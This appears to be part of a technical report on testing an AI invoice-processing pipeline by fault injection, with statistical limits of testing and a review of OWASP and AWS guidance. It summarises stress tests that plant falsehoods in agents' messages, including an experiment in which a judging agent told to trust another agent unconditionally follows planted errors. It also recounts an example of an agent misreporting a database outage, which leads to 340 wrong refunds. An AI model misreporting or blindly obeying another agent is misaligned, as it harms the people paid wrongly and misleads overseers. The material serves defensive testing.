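| All as above | | | 28 |
| Coverage of the second model | 50% | 32% | 35 |
| Coverage of the order check | 95% | 90% | 36 |
| Invoices without an order | 20% | 40% | 46 |
| Reader's error rate | 2% | 4% | 56 |
| Orders that copy their amount from the Reader | None | A quarter | 66 |

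The last row describes a shortcut a busy company might take. An employee orders something by telephone, the invoice arrives, and the software creates the missing purchase order from the Reader's record, so the order check compares 48,000 with 48,000 and approves the invoice. If every purchase order were created this way, the company would pay 180 of the 200 wrong amounts.

The ranking depends on how far each value moves. But a high error rate leads to more held invoices, while orders copied from invoices make the check look better because everything matches. The company can look for copied orders by counting those created after their invoices arrived.

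### Testing by fault injection

Fault injection means causing faults on purpose and observing what the system does. Zhou and colleagues write that early techniques imitated hardware faults by altering the state of a processor or its memory, and that later tools disrupted messages between programs. Chaos engineering applies fault injection to live systems. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a set of stress tests for agents, traces chaos engineering to Netflix's Simian Army.

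Crashing components is the easier half of the job. For semantic errors, the tester also has to insert plausible wrong values at each boundary.

| Boundary | Plausible wrong value | Crash or loss | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader to order check | 48,000 instead of 4,800 | The Reader stops halfway | The check holds the wrong amount, and the deadline triggers a restart |
| Order records to order check | An outdated price | The database does not answer | The code holds the invoice in both cases |
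| Second model to comparison | The same wrong amount as the Reader's | No answer | The wrong amount gets through, and the missing answer causes a hold |
| Approver to payment gate | An amount altered after the first check | The record disappears | The gate refuses to pay |
| Bank to payment gate | A confirmation for another invoice | The confirmation disappears | The gate rejects the wrong confirmation, and resending causes no second payment |

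A database that doesn't respond needs a separate test because software can mistake "no answer" for "no order". The invoice would then go to the second model, which catches 50 percent of errors instead of 95. *ASI08*, an unofficial guide to cascading failures, gives an invented example of the same mistake, in which a customer database is down for maintenance and an agent reports that customers have no history. Later agents then issue 340 incorrect refunds, each too small to need approval.

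For each injected value, the tester should record how many boundaries it crosses and how long any copy survives. Suppose the order check holds a planted 48,000 within two seconds, but the amount stays in the shared record for four hours until the clerk corrects it. Although the value traveled only one step, a cash-flow report could have used it at any time in those four hours. An unusual figure, such as 48,137.20 in place of 4,813.72, makes copies easier to find.

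The test also needs controls. Zhou and colleagues sent undamaged messages through the same interceptor, so that the clean and faulty runs differed only in the fault. They also confirmed that each fault had reached its target. Otherwise, a run that ended before the injection could be mistaken for a success for the defenses.

The wrong values should come from the Reader's recorded mistakes where possible. Huang and colleagues, in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, inserted mistakes into agents' responses and found that an added inspector agent recovered up to 96.4 percent of the errors. But an inspector might do much worse on misreadings it shares with the Reader.

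### Tools for agents

The available tools differ mainly in where they inject faults. AgentChaos, which Tan, Sun and colleagues released in 2026, alters the replies that a model's provider sends, so developers don't have to change the agents' code. Its project page lists 65 fault configurations, tested on five agent systems with four models. Success rates fell by up to about 50 percentage points. Truncated and empty replies did some of the worst damage because they spread silently, and attempts to diagnose truncation were right only 4.3 percent of the time. AgentChaos could test the Reader, but testing the order database or the bank would require a tool that intercepts their responses.

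*AgentCheck* (2026) describes such a tool, which changes what an agent's tools return. Five agent configurations, most of them using small or older models, passed 92 percent of tests with faults in tool execution but only 48 percent of those with faults in data quality.

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) covers more of the pipeline, with 15 fault types injected in three ways: editing prompts, rewriting what agents send, and rerouting or repeating messages. A separate language model writes plausible falsehoods into the content while keeping it coherent. The main score is the share of originally solved tasks that the system still solves with the fault present.

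In MetaGPT, which writes software in a fixed sequence of steps, the score stayed above 93 percent when messages looped, multiplied or went to the wrong agents, because ordinary code filtered them. With invented facts, the score fell to 45 percent using GPT-5 and 23 percent using DeepSeek-V3. The stronger model did worse in a system that answers questions about tables, where Jia and colleagues told the judging agent to trust another agent unconditionally and then planted errors in that agent's reasoning. GPT-5 mostly followed the instruction and scored 6 percent, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and scored 71 percent. The order check in the invoice pipeline can't be corrupted this way because it has no prompt.

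*MAS-FIRE* also separates noticing a fault, fixing it and finishing the task. An Approver that queries the 48,000 but then pays it would have noticed the fault without fixing it. Jia and colleagues ran each task only once per condition. Because agents vary from run to run, some tasks might have failed the second time even without an injected fault, so a company should repeat its clean runs too.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) provides a mix of test faults based on incidents from 1,774 public repositories of software that connects agents to tools. The faults can be permanent, temporary or intermittent. The paper recommends using this mix for stress testing rather than certification, because public reports do not represent all incidents. The software in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) records each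 injected fault in the same log entry as the action it affected, which makes the fault's path easier to follow.

Even with a log, finding the cause of a failure is hard. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) removed the fault labels from 275 recorded runs and asked language models which fault had occurred and where. The models' accuracy was low, though giving them a matching fault-free run helped with some faults.

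### What a clean test can show

Suppose 3,000 test invoices produce no wrong payments. If the runs are independent and each has a probability *p* of producing a wrong payment, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^3000. This is 5 percent when *p* is about 0.1 percent, so the company can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 0.1 percent. In general, *n* runs without a failure give a 95 percent upper limit of about 3/*n*.

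The full design would probably fail this test. It pays a wrong amount on 0.28 percent of invoices, so it should make about eight wrong payments in 3,000 invoices, and the chance of making none is roughly one in 4,500.

Fault injection can reduce the number of runs needed. If the order check catches all 300 injected misreadings taken from the Reader's real mistakes, its coverage is probably at least 99 percent. With a known error rate of 2 percent, at most 0.02 percent of invoices with orders would then lead to a wrong payment. Showing this without injection would take 15,000 clean runs.

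The number of independent cases is also easy to overestimate. If the 3,000 invoices come from 30 suppliers and the Reader always handles a supplier's template the same way, the test contains only about 30 independent cases, and the upper limit is nearly 10 percent.

Aircraft reliability targets are far beyond what this kind of testing can confirm. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), consider a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it first failed would take an expected 1.14 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

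Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement does not help enough. Under Butler and Finelli's model, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs from one program to reach the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. They allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but run quickly in tests. An invoice pipeline can benefit from this exception because testers can run many invoices in parallel, and its target is also much less strict. Showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, but someone has to know the correct amount for each invoice.

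Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by another route. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failure, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

The chance of another failure-free period of the same length is therefore only one half. After 3,000 clean invoices, the chance that the next 3,000 will be clean is likewise one half. To be confident of even a one-half chance of a billion failure-free hours, an observer would need to test the program for a billion hours without a failure, unless they already had strong reasons to trust it. Littlewood and Strigini found that a good development process, past experience and formal proofs add some confidence, but not enough to replace that much testing.

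### After a model update or a change of inputs

These calculations apply only to the version the company tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a bug fix may introduce a new fault, and that only a long run without failures can build confidence that it did not. Engineers can inspect the changed lines of an ordinary program, but a model update can change how the Reader handles any invoice, and the company usually cannot inspect the difference. After each update, the company should rerun the whole test and treat the old results as weak evidence.

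The test inputs must also resemble those in operation. Suppose 2 percent of invoices use the "4.800,0" format and the Reader misreads 80 percent of them, but only 0.4 percent of the others. Its overall error rate is about 2 percent. If new suppliers raise the format's share to 10 percent, the error rate becomes 8.4 percent. With the same coverage, wrong payments rise from 28 to 117, although nobody has changed the model or the code.

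### How the design compares with current guidance

OWASP (2025), which publishes guidance on software security, includes cascading failures in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Henderson and Nagpal's draft of that entry, *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI*, defines a cascading failure as a single error that passes from agent to agent and causes wider harm. It lists hallucination as a possible starting point, so the definition covers semantic errors as well as attacks.

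Many of the recommended controls suit other faults better. *OWASP ASI08*, a summary by the security vendor PointGuard AI, lists isolation boundaries, short-lived credentials, tamper-evident logs and circuit breakers. A circuit breaker stops calls to a service after repeated failures. In the unofficial *ASI08* guide's example, the breaker stops calls after five failures, but it counts a call that returns 48,000 as a success.

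The company could set the breaker to count held invoices instead. The full design holds about four in every hundred. Twelve or more in a batch of a hundred should occur by chance less than once in a thousand batches, so the orchestrator could pause the Reader when the count reaches twelve. The count could reveal a bad model update if the checks catch the new errors.

*Build resilient generative AI agents*, from Amazon's cloud computing business AWS, recommends making each tool its own containment domain and checking messages for invalid date ranges, inconsistent fields and outdated data. The 48,000 could pass all three checks, so the design also compares it with the order. AWS's *Appendix A* assigns a high risk to omitting fault-isolated layers, repeat-safe actions or tiered human approval, and a medium risk to not monitoring the spread of hallucinations. The medium rating seems low for a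 pipeline that can pay invoices.

AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* calls for injecting faults at least monthly, writing down the criteria for passing, and blocking releases that fail. Its example faults are throttling, broken machines and network failures. A company that processes invoices should also inject plausible but wrong amounts, and run the tests after every model update as well as monthly.

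AWS's *AGENTREL05-BP01 Design modular, fault-tolerant agentic reasoning components* advises switching to an alternative model when the main one is degraded, and logging which was used. Switching models without redrawing the regions could undermine the design. If the Reader's provider has an outage and the Reader switches to the second model's provider, both readings may come from the same model, which removes most of the comparison's value. During such an outage, the payment gate should hold every invoice that has no purchase order.
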